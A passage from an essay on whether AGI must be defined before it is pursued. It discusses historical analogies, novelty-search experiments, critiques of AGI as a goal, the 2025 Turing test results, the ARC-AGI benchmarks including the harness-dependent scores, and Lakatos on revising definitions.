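Other searches were hopeless. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold by heating, dissolving and mixing it. These methods could not have worked, because chemical reactions rearrange an atom's electrons but don't change its nucleus, which determines whether the atom is gold. Physicists did make small amounts of gold in 1941, but they did it by bombarding mercury with neutrons. Perpetual motion machines are impossible by any method. The Academy of Sciences in Paris announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for them, and in the following century physicists explained the failures with the law of conservation of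 energy.

The failures of alchemy and perpetual motion count against optimism about unknown routes, but they don't support the view that AGI must be defined before it is pursued. An assayer could test whether a metal was gold, and anyone could see whether a wheel had stopped turning. Alchemists and inventors of perpetual motion machines had better tests for success than AGI researchers have, but those tests didn't make their goals reachable.

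### Counting only the successes

The history is easy to misread because people mostly write about goals that somebody reached. Suppose people pursued 100 goals with no known route and reached 10. A historian of great inventions studies those 10 and truthfully reports that every one began without a known route. A reader might conclude that such searches usually succeed, although 90 out of 100 failed.

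Nobody knows how often people succeed when they pursue a goal without a known route. Failed projects leave fewer records, people quietly redefine some goals until they can meet them, and other goals, such as cheap power from nuclear fusion, are still undecided. The record of dismissals is skewed too. Writers like to quote Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong, but a fair count would also include dismissals that turned out to be right, such as the Academy's. Szilard's success therefore shows that people can reach a goal without knowing the route at the start, but it is almost no help in estimating the odds for AGI.

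### Has anyone shown that AGI is impossible?

The lack of a definition or a known route would not matter if AGI were impossible, like perpetual motion. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that it is. According to Rapaport's reconstruction of their case in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), they hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and mind, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. They say no such model is possible because the brain is a "complex system". Averaging over its behaviour loses information, and what it does next depends on much more than its last step or two.

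Goertzel and Pennachin had already rejected the comparison with perpetual motion in their 2007 book. They wrote that well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, whereas nothing in known science rules out AGI.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, finds a gap in the argument. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that there cannot be a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, but they give evidence only that nobody knows one. They cite the problem of telling whether a program will stop as an example of a mathematical impossibility, but offer no comparable proof about brains. They accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and cite eminent physicists who thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport replies that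 prehistoric hunters could not have imagined calculus either.

Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires a perfect model of the brain. A balloonist doesn't need to calculate the movement of every molecule of gas. Landgrebe and Smith themselves list steam engines among the systems that resist full mathematical analysis, yet engineers build them. People cope with a complicated world with incomplete knowledge of it, so it is unclear why a machine would need complete knowledge to do as well. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

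Rapaport seems to be right. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that present techniques are not enough, which was also Rutherford's position in 1933. But if they are right that engineers cannot predict in detail what a complex system will do, then it might be possible to build a machine as complicated as a brain but very hard to be sure how it would behave. Rapaport's reply removes one reason for ruling out AGI, but it gives no reason to expect it.

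### Pursuing an idea without believing it

A researcher could pursue AGI while thinking that she will probably fail, though people often argue as if working on it meant believing that it will arrive. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew a similar distinction for scientific theories in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, while to pursue it is to work on it and see how far it goes. He thought that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but could reasonably pursue one that had solved far fewer if it was making faster progress than its rivals. Galileo's physics, for example, explained much less than Aristotle's did at the time, but it was doing well enough on a few problems to be worth developing.

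A project can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. Suppose one costs $2 million and has a 1% chance of producing something worth $500 million. Its expected value is $5 million, so a sponsor who can afford many such bets should take this one. With AGI, though, the sponsor would have to guess both the chance of success, because there is no known route, and the value, because without a definition she doesn't know what she would be getting.

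The value could also be negative, as Gubrud's worry about an arms race suggests. Szilard assigned his patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret, because he feared what others would do with a chain reaction. If someone thinks AGI would be catastrophic, their reason not to pursue it gets stronger as success becomes more likely.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proposed a more practical condition in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He argued that a problem is important only if researchers have an "attack", meaning a reasonable way to start, however valuable its solution would be. He noted that he and his colleagues had never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no attack, although success would have made them rich and famous.

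Having an attack on a problem requires much less than knowing a route to its solution. Szilard had an attack in 1933 because he could test elements one after another, but he would not have had one two years earlier, before James Chadwick discovered the neutron. Hamming's rule is good advice for someone choosing how to spend next year, but if a whole field followed it strictly, nobody would look for new attacks. AGI differs from antigravity because researchers have things to try, such as training larger models or giving them new ways to learn. People still disagree about whether these are attacks on AGI or on something easier.

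### Early success on the wrong path

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this doubt in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Alchemists had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt, which encouraged them to keep trying to make gold for centuries. Dreyfus thought that AI researchers were making the same mistake. Their programs had some dramatic early successes on simple tasks, and then progress slowed. His brother Stuart later compared their optimism to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

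Dreyfus was right that an early success need not lie on a path to the goal, since a monkey that climbs a tree has solved none of the problems of building a rocket. His point weakens Laudan's rule, because a theory or technique can make faster progress than its rivals and still be heading for a dead end. But some early successes do lie on the path. The Wrights' glides of 1902 were progress towards powered flight, because gliders and aeroplanes both need control in the air, and the brothers had largely solved that problem for aeroplanes by solving it for gliders.

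To answer Dreyfus, then, a researcher has to show that her system has solved some problem that AGI would also have to solve. She can't do that without saying something about what AGI requires, though she doesn't need a complete definition. Rising benchmark scores aren't enough on their own. Scores on many benchmarks have risen sharply since 2025, but Dreyfus would ask what else a machine with those scores can do.

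His argument also has limits. He was attacking programs that followed rules written by people, but today's leading systems learn mostly from examples, so a failure of the older programs would not necessarily carry over to them. Rapaport adds that a ladder too short to reach the Moon may still help astronauts climb into the rocket.

It seems reasonable for some people to pursue AGI with only a rough description of it. They have approaches to try, nobody has shown that the goal is impossible, and they can learn from failures if they look for them. These reasons support the pursuit only if the benefits are worth the risks, and they don't show that everyone in the field should join in.

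### Programs as experiments

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave another reason to build before defining. They described each new program as an experiment that "poses a question to nature". Their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, compared its present situation with its goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. By running it on logic problems and puzzles, they could find out how far this method would go without first agreeing on what intelligence was.

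People learned something from chess programs in this way. But they can learn from an experiment only if its result could show that they were wrong. If a team builds a program, sees what it does well and then announces that this was what it meant to test, the team has not tested anything.

The General Problem Solver also relied on the intuitive assumption that the way to reach a goal is to keep reducing the distance to it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed in *Abandoning Objectives* that this approach can fail badly.

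### Robots that ignored the goal

Lehman and Stanley simulated a small robot that had a fixed time to get from one point in a maze to another. A neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, steered the robot using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm improved the networks by testing a population of 250, favouring those with high scores, and making altered copies of them. A run could test up to 250,000 robots and succeeded if one finished within five units of the goal.

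The experiment compared ways of scoring. In the ordinary version, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the goal. In the other version, called novelty search, the goal did not affect the score at all. A robot scored well if it finished somewhere that other robots had not:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours

Here x is the place where the robot finished and ρ(x) is its novelty. Each μᵢ is one of the k nearest places where other robots finished, taken from the current population and a stored list of earlier robots that were unusual at the time. In the mazes, "dist" was the square of the ordinary distance, and k was 15. If k were 3 and the three nearest finishing points were 1, 2 and 3 units away, the robot would score (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. If they were 10, 11 and 12 units away, it would score about 121.7. Equally isolated finishing points score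 the same, however far they are from the goal.

As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that gave the robots random scores.

| Maze | Novelty search | Scoring by distance to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze both methods always worked, but scoring by distance took about three times as many trials, 56,334 on average against 18,274. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal. Robots that entered these dead ends got high scores, so the algorithm kept copying those robots, while robots on the right path scored badly because the path first led away from the goal. In this maze, scoring by distance did no better than assigning scores at random.

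Novelty search also did better than scoring by distance in other mazes. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs, while scoring by distance never solved it. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports that novelty search solved its hardest map in 14 of 50 runs and scoring by distance in none. Lehman and Stanley also tested both methods on a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance walked.

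### What the mazes can and cannot support

Kenneth Stanley draws a very broad lesson from this work. In slides for a workshop on innovation, he tells a story he calls "universal" about Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like and letting a program vary them. Someone bred a skull this way, but when a computer searched for the same skull by favouring pictures that resembled it, the results were terrible even after 30,000 generations. The pictures that had led to the skull did not look like skulls, and people had picked them because they were interesting for other reasons.

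That claim goes further than the experiments do. Removing two of the maze's outer walls ruined novelty search, because robots could always find somewhere new to go by wandering into the empty space outside. AGI researchers face a similar problem, because a program can differ from earlier programs in endless ways, most of which have nothing to do with intelligence.

Deciding what counted as new also relied on knowing the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished because the task was to get to a place. When they counted robots as different only if the robots' final distances from the goal differed, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Someone who didn't know what the robots were for could not have known which kind of difference to reward. Novelty search did not use the goal to score robots, but the program still had to check whether any of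 them had reached it so that the search would stop.

Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". They suggest using it to find a rough solution, then improving that solution by the usual method. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes a method that learned how to weight novelty against closeness to the goal. It settled on a fairly even mixture and did about as well as novelty search alone.

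The more defensible lesson is that a measure of progress can seem sensible and still mislead. In the hard maze, distance to the goal was exact and easy to calculate, but worthless as a guide. Researchers who define AGI early and score every system by how near it comes may therefore pursue approaches that never get there, and so may those who skip the definition and trust rising graphs, as Sohl-Dickstein does. The sensible precaution is for different researchers to try different approaches, including some that do not raise the usual scores.

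### The case against AGI as a north star

A field that wants many approaches may be better off without a single goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that organising AI research around AGI makes it harder to choose good goals. They describe six traps, which they think already existed in AI research and which talk of AGI makes worse:

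- Illusion of consensus. People use the same term and assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science. When a goal is vague, it is hard to say what result would count against a claim. Researchers explore, find something, and then present it as if they had set out to test it.
- Presuming value-neutrality. A definition of AGI involves choices about which abilities matter, but researchers present it as purely technical. The paper's examples include Legg and Hutter's formula.
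- Goal lottery. Money, fashion or luck leads researchers to adopt a goal that has little merit, such as the top score on a popular benchmark.
- Generality debt. By calling a system general, its builders can put off deciding what it is for, much as a borrower puts off paying.
- Normalized exclusion. The people whom AI affects, experts from other disciplines and researchers without huge computers have little say in what the field tries to do.

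Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, that the field pursue many goals in many ways, and that more communities and disciplines help choose them. For example, they would spread computing power more evenly among different kinds of AI research.

The charge of bad science is the most damaging to the attempt-first view because it draws on Newell and Simon's own defence, that programs are experiments. If they are, their builders ought to say beforehand what would count as failure, and the stated aim of building AGI doesn't specify that. A team can do so without defining AGI, for example by predicting that its new system will learn an unfamiliar game in ten hours and then reporting what happens.

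The paper's remedy works less well for the goal lottery. People chase benchmark scores because those goals are specific, so making goals more specific could encourage more of this. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are themselves wary of the ARC benchmark, Chollet's attempt to measure general intelligence, because high scores attract publicity. Pluralism addresses this problem better than specificity, since nobody can chase every score at once.

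### Is it too early to aim at AGI?

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Boris Kriuk also wants researchers to aim at something else, but he proposes a single replacement. He lists seven problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve. It would need to learn from little data, cope with unfamiliar situations, combine ideas in new ways and learn new things without forgetting old ones. It would also need to recognize gaps in its knowledge, work out what people want from incomplete instructions, and adapt when its surroundings change.

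Kriuk argues that most of these are one problem, which is that people still have to do the adapting for their machines. He says researchers can measure progress on adaptation but not on AGI, and he argues that aiming directly at AGI adds nothing. In his view, researchers either solve adaptation along the way, in which case they would do better to work on it openly, or they hope to manage without solving it by making systems larger, which he doubts will work.

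Kriuk's measure is the average degree to which a system chooses its own settings, such as how fast it learns, with more important settings counting for more. Suppose a system has four equally important settings. It chooses one entirely and half-chooses another, while people choose the other two. It scores (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.375. If someone then splits one of the human-chosen settings into five, there are eight equally important settings and the score falls to about 0.19, although the system is the same. Kriuk acknowledges that the score depends on the list of settings and asks researchers to publish theirs. The measure still falls some way short of the clear target that his argument needs.

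The seven problems are a useful list and give researchers a way to answer Dreyfus. But they support a claim about what to work on next more than a claim that AGI is the wrong goal. The Wrights wanted to fly and spent years on control, which would be an odd reason to call their pursuit of flight premature. Kriuk also chose his list by asking what AGI would need, so the vaguer goal guides even his alternative.

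### Why keep a vague common goal?

The best reply to both critics is that a shared goal can be useful while it is still vague, as long as people use more specific goals to measure their work. If every team had only its own specific goal, one might improve translation and another planning, but nobody would be responsible for asking whether one machine could do both, or could learn a third thing that neither team had thought of. Researchers adopted the term AGI because they felt their field had stopped asking this.

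Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a version of this reply. They describe the levels of AGI proposed by Google DeepMind researchers as a serious attempt to bring disagreements into the open, and they concede that there may be a way to keep AGI as a goal while avoiding the traps. Nor do they object to unifying goals in general, since agreement may be crucial in cases such as the response to climate change. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a north star because they want one large vision for the whole field, which works against having many goals. They add that the word is now so closely associated with hype that a careful definition may not fix the problem.

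If the field does need an overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, so vagueness alone cannot disqualify a common goal. They could fairly reply that people know much more about how to test whether a medicine or a tool helps its users than about how to test whether a machine is generally intelligent. Their better argument is that even if AGI is a reasonable goal for a field to have among others, it may be unreasonable to give it most of the field's money and computing power, especially when nobody can say how likely the search is to succeed.

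## How have tests of machine intelligence fixed in advance fared?

If the definition-first view is right, a test written before any machine can pass it should settle the argument once a machine does. Two well-known tests let us check this. Alan Turing proposed one in 1950, and a machine passed it in 2025. Chollet published the first of his ARC tests in 2019, and by September 2026 one AI model had a nearly perfect score on the third. The researchers who reported these results did not conclude that either machine was AGI.

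### Why Turing replaced the question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and admitted that he ought to start by defining "machine" and "think", but he declined to. If the meaning of these words lay in how people ordinarily used them, he wrote, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed replacing the question with one he could state in fairly unambiguous words.

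His new question was about a game. A man and a woman sit in one room and exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place, and whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Later in the paper he had a man play the woman's part. In the version most people now call the Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

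The players type, so the machine doesn't have to look or sound like a person, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. The answer to the sum comes after 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. A person might easily make that mistake, and a machine that always answered quickly and correctly would give itself away.

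Turing acknowledged that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the imitation game for that reason. He called this objection a very strong one, but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine played well. On his account, then, losing the game would prove little about whether a machine can think.

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. He did not make this figure a pass mark. He called the original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which makes him sound like Bridgman, but he was less strict. He accepted that people would disagree about whether his game was a fair substitute for the question, so he thought they could not drop it altogether.

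### The experiment of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person played eight rounds, four of them as the interrogator. In each round the interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, in which the typical conversation had eight messages.

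They tested three language models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1 from Meta, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 with two sets of instructions each. In the plain version, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. In the other, they also gave it the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world.

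| AI system | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed would choose the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen decided beforehand that a system would pass if interrogators could not reliably do better than guessing, and both models passed with the persona. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than they chose the real people. ELIZA was included as a check, because careless interrogators would have chosen it about half the time as well.

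Turing's prediction set a lower threshold, requiring interrogators to be wrong at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 met it even without the persona, and ELIZA missed it by only seven points. Turing never said which threshold should count, so whether GPT-4.5 passed without the persona depends on which one people use.

A later experiment in Finnish gave a similar result, although its designers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges gave the right final answer in 17 games and the wrong one in 16, and were undecided in three. This is much weaker evidence, because in only 36 games, judges who were moderately good at spotting the machine could easily have got such a result by chance.

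### Why passing did not settle the matter

Jones and Bergen concluded that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly measure intelligence, after looking at what interrogators talked about. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind of questioning Turing had imagined, in only 12%. Interrogators who judged a player human because it didn't know something tended to be right. Some interrogators judged the chatbot ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

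The effect of the persona is even better evidence for this conclusion. GPT-4.5's success rate rose from 36% to 73% when it had instructions about slang, punctuation and how much knowledge to show, and those instructions can't have doubled its intelligence.

Jones and Bergen defend the use of a persona by pointing out that people wrote ELIZA's behaviour too, and that a language model is capable partly because it can change its manner easily. This seems right, and nothing in Turing's rules forbids instructions. They also argue that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, because in every game it has to seem more human than an actual person. That is less convincing, because an interrogator who judges both players by their style can still be won over by style alone.

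Many critics had rejected the test long before any machine passed it. Some had argued since the 1960s that it was too easy, because people are readily fooled, and others that it was too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest. Chollet rejected it in 2019. None of these critics changed their standard in 2025. But anyone who had accepted the test as a measure of intelligence had to accept the result or explain what was wrong with the test.

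### Chollet's definition

Chollet tried to avoid this situation by defining intelligence first and then designing a test to fit. His 2019 paper defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Skill alone is not enough, because developers can raise it as far as they like by building the right answers into a program or giving it so much practice that little is unfamiliar. Chollet's definition therefore takes account of the system's priors (the relevant knowledge it starts with), the experience it gets while learning, and how far the final tasks differ from those it has practised.

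His full formula contains weights and averages. Without them, the core of it, for systems that reach the same level of skill at one task, is roughly

efficiency = difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs learn a new card game equally well. The game's difficulty is 0.6, and both programs start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second needs 0.9, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.6. If the second program's developers had written a strategy into it to replace the practice, they would have increased its priors instead, and its score would still have been low.

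Chollet measured these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, so his full formula, like Legg and Hutter's, can't be calculated exactly. The ARC tests are a practical substitute. Their designers try to require only knowledge that nearly everyone acquires in early childhood, such as that objects don't vanish and that some groups are larger than others, so that people and machines start roughly level. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one is meant to give little help with the next.

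### Three versions of the test

Scores on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That year ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, offered $600,000 for a score above 85%. More than 1,430 teams competed, and the best scored 55.5%.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. The best AI system scored about 4% at launch. The winner of that year's competition, which limited teams' computing power, scored 24%. In 2026 the best score passed 90%.

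ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal, then reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games with no preparation. ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If the person takes 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring increases the penalty for trying everything until something works. An AI gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the person.

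The Decoder reported that the best model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, and in April ARC Prize revised the best score to 0.50%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software through which a model receives a test's tasks and acts on them.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
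|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

### Why one model has two scores

With the Standard harness, Astra keeps nothing from earlier in a game except the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, and the software condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard arrangement in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two memory features on, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed all six levels.

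ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal conditions, so its scores can be compared across companies. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its own maker designed for it. People often confused the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

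It is less clear which figure matters more for AGI. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness. But the people who played the games remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, so it seems fairer to compare them with a machine that can do the same. The memory features are also general, unlike the harness that researchers at Duke University built by hand, with which a model scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on one they didn't. Still, the original test hadn't settled how much memory to allow, and ARC Prize had to address the question once the answer made a difference of 37 points. The Commissioners of Longitude similarly had to decide whether a navigator could correct for a watch that gained steadily.

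The human standard is also ambiguous. The Decoder reported in March that the human figure for each game came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In September ARC Prize described it as the median among the players who completed the level, which is easier to match. But the difference can't explain much of Astra's improvement. Even if the median player needed twice as many actions as the second-best, a model's score on a level it completed could at most quadruple, and four times 0.37% is less than 2%.

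Astra did very well by the easier standard. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and says this was wrong for the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model the best his organisation had ever tested.

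ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most of what people do has neither.

Chollet's definition gives another reason to be cautious about the score, which accounts for how much experience a model needs within a game but not for what it learned beforehand. ARC Prize used unpublished games, which stops a model from memorising them, but a company can still train its model on thousands of similar ones. A model trained this way would bring far more relevant knowledge to the test than a member of the public does, which should lower its score under Chollet's formula. So even someone who accepts his definition can't tell from the 99.9% score how intelligent Astra is.

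### Poor tests and trained-for tests

When a machine passes a test and people remain unconvinced, the test may have lacked construct validity, meaning that it measured something other than the ability people cared about. Skill at chess turned out to be a poor proxy for general intelligence, and a humanlike chat style seems to be another.

A test can also stop being a good proxy because people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of days patients have a fever is a reasonable sign of whether they are recovering. If an insurer starts paying clinics for lower counts, some will hand out aspirin, which reduces the fevers but leaves the parasites in the blood.

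*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a similar problem with the earlier ARC tests. Once developers had enough training data aimed at a test, even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles became vulnerable to overfitting, in which a system learns the peculiarities of a test instead of the ability it is meant to measure. This was one reason the ARC tests changed from puzzles to games.

Researchers can often tell these two problems apart. If a test is a poor proxy, a system may pass without having the ability, even if nobody trained it for the test. If the problem is overfitting, the score should fall when the examiner changes the details of the tasks but not the ability they require, as it did in the Duke experiment. Astra's results don't look like simple memorisation, because the games it scored on were unpublished. ARC Prize also found that Astra recorded the rules of unfamiliar games in a shorthand it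 made up as it played. But that doesn't show how much practice with similar games had helped it.

Training for a test can also be a legitimate way to learn the skill it measures. Someone who practises for months to pass a driving test usually learns to drive, but the skill must carry over to roads that were not part of the test.

A less flattering explanation for continued doubt is that the doubters changed the standard because they disliked the result. Supporters of a machine can change it too. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, has warned that a company can claim to have reached AGI by lowering the standard. But people also have good reasons to revise their standards, so a changed standard does not show that anyone is being evasive.

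### What to do about a hollow cube

Mathematicians have had a long argument of this kind about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that the same sum works for prisms, pyramids and many other solids. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

V − E + F = 2

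Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retold what happened next as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. The teacher offers a proof. He asks the class to imagine cutting one face out of a thin rubber polyhedron and stretching the rest flat on the blackboard. He then divides the flattened faces into triangles and removes them one at a time, so that the sum never changes. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1. Adding back the face cut out at the start makes 2.

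A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a cubic hole inside it. It has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier discovered this exception in about 1812, after seeing minerals in which one crystal sat inside another, transparent one.

Another pupil, Delta, says that the hollow cube is a "monster" and not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. Alpha replies with two triangular pyramids joined along one edge, which have a single connected surface but give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds a condition that excludes them and says that this is what he meant by "polyhedron".

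Alpha jokingly asks Delta why he doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. That would make the formula always true but uninformative. The mathematician Ludwig Schläfli did something similar in 1852, when he rejected a star-shaped solid because it didn't satisfy the formula. When Alpha produces a picture frame, for which V − E + F = 0, Delta still adds a condition to exclude that too, and insists that he isn't narrowing the meaning of "polyhedron".

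Lakatos called Delta's method monster-barring. He objected that Delta chooses each new definition only to get rid of the latest exception. He did not object to changing definitions as such. The teacher remarks that people often propose definitions only when a counterexample turns up, because until then they assumed that everyone knew what the word covered.

A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails for the exception. Nobody can cut one face out of a hollow cube and stretch the rest flat, because the inner and outer surfaces are separate. Mathematicians can therefore limit the theorem to solids for which the stretching works. This also excludes the hollow cube, but it gives a reason for doing so, and that reason applies to solids nobody has thought of yet.

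Later mathematicians also learned from the exceptions that V − E + F describes the shape of a surface. It is 2 for any surface that can be inflated into a sphere, so the hollow cube, which has two such surfaces, gives 4. It is 0 for a surface with one tunnel through it, such as the picture frame. Bağçe and Başkent, in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, quote the mathematician Henri Lebesgue's remark that the first important ideas of topology, the study of properties that survive stretching, came from work on polyhedra.

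### Telling revision from evasion

For a test of AGI, the counterpart of Euler's formula is the claim that any machine that passes is generally intelligent. A machine that passes but seems to lack something important is a possible counterexample. Someone who then changes the test is revising it honestly if she can say what the old test failed to measure, and if her reason would apply equally to a rival's machine or a human being. She should also admit that the old claim was wrong, just as Lakatos's teacher refuses to rescue a faulty step in his proof by announcing what he had "meant". Finally, she should say what result would satisfy her next time, because otherwise she can keep excluding machines indefinitely.

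By these standards, people who gave up the Turing test after 2025 had a good reason if they cited the effect of the persona. The experiment showed that instructions about style could double a model's success, which is a fault in the test regardless of one's view of GPT-4.5. Those who said only that the machine didn't "really" think would be in Delta's position.

The same standards apply to Ng's warning. If a company announces that AGI means whatever its newest model can do, it has copied Alpha's joke definition. But a low bar isn't necessarily dishonest. Some definitions of AGI require a machine to match experts in every field, and an ordinary adult is arguably a better standard for human-level intelligence. The company's definition would be more credible if it had chosen it before knowing how its model would score, and if it would also call a competitor's model AGI with the same results.

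The ARC tests have fared fairly well. ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025. The winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 that year scored only 24%, so ARC Prize can't have created the new test because a system had passed the old one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, such as exploring and remembering, two months before the test's release. ARC Prize has also kept reporting scores on the older versions.

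ARC Prize's claims for ARC-AGI-3 were also modest, although some of the publicity was less careful. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the test as an alarm for AGI. Chollet himself, according to Semafor, said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize took essentially the same view of Astra's result in September, calling it meaningful progress but declining to call it AGI.

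The weak point of the ARC series is its rule for choosing tasks. ARC Prize describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so it deliberately looks for tasks that machines still do badly. This is a sensible way to find out what machines lack, but it also means that each time a machine passes, another test will follow for as long as anyone can think of a suitable task. The series would end when nobody could find one, but ARC Prize hasn't said how long people would have to look before giving up.

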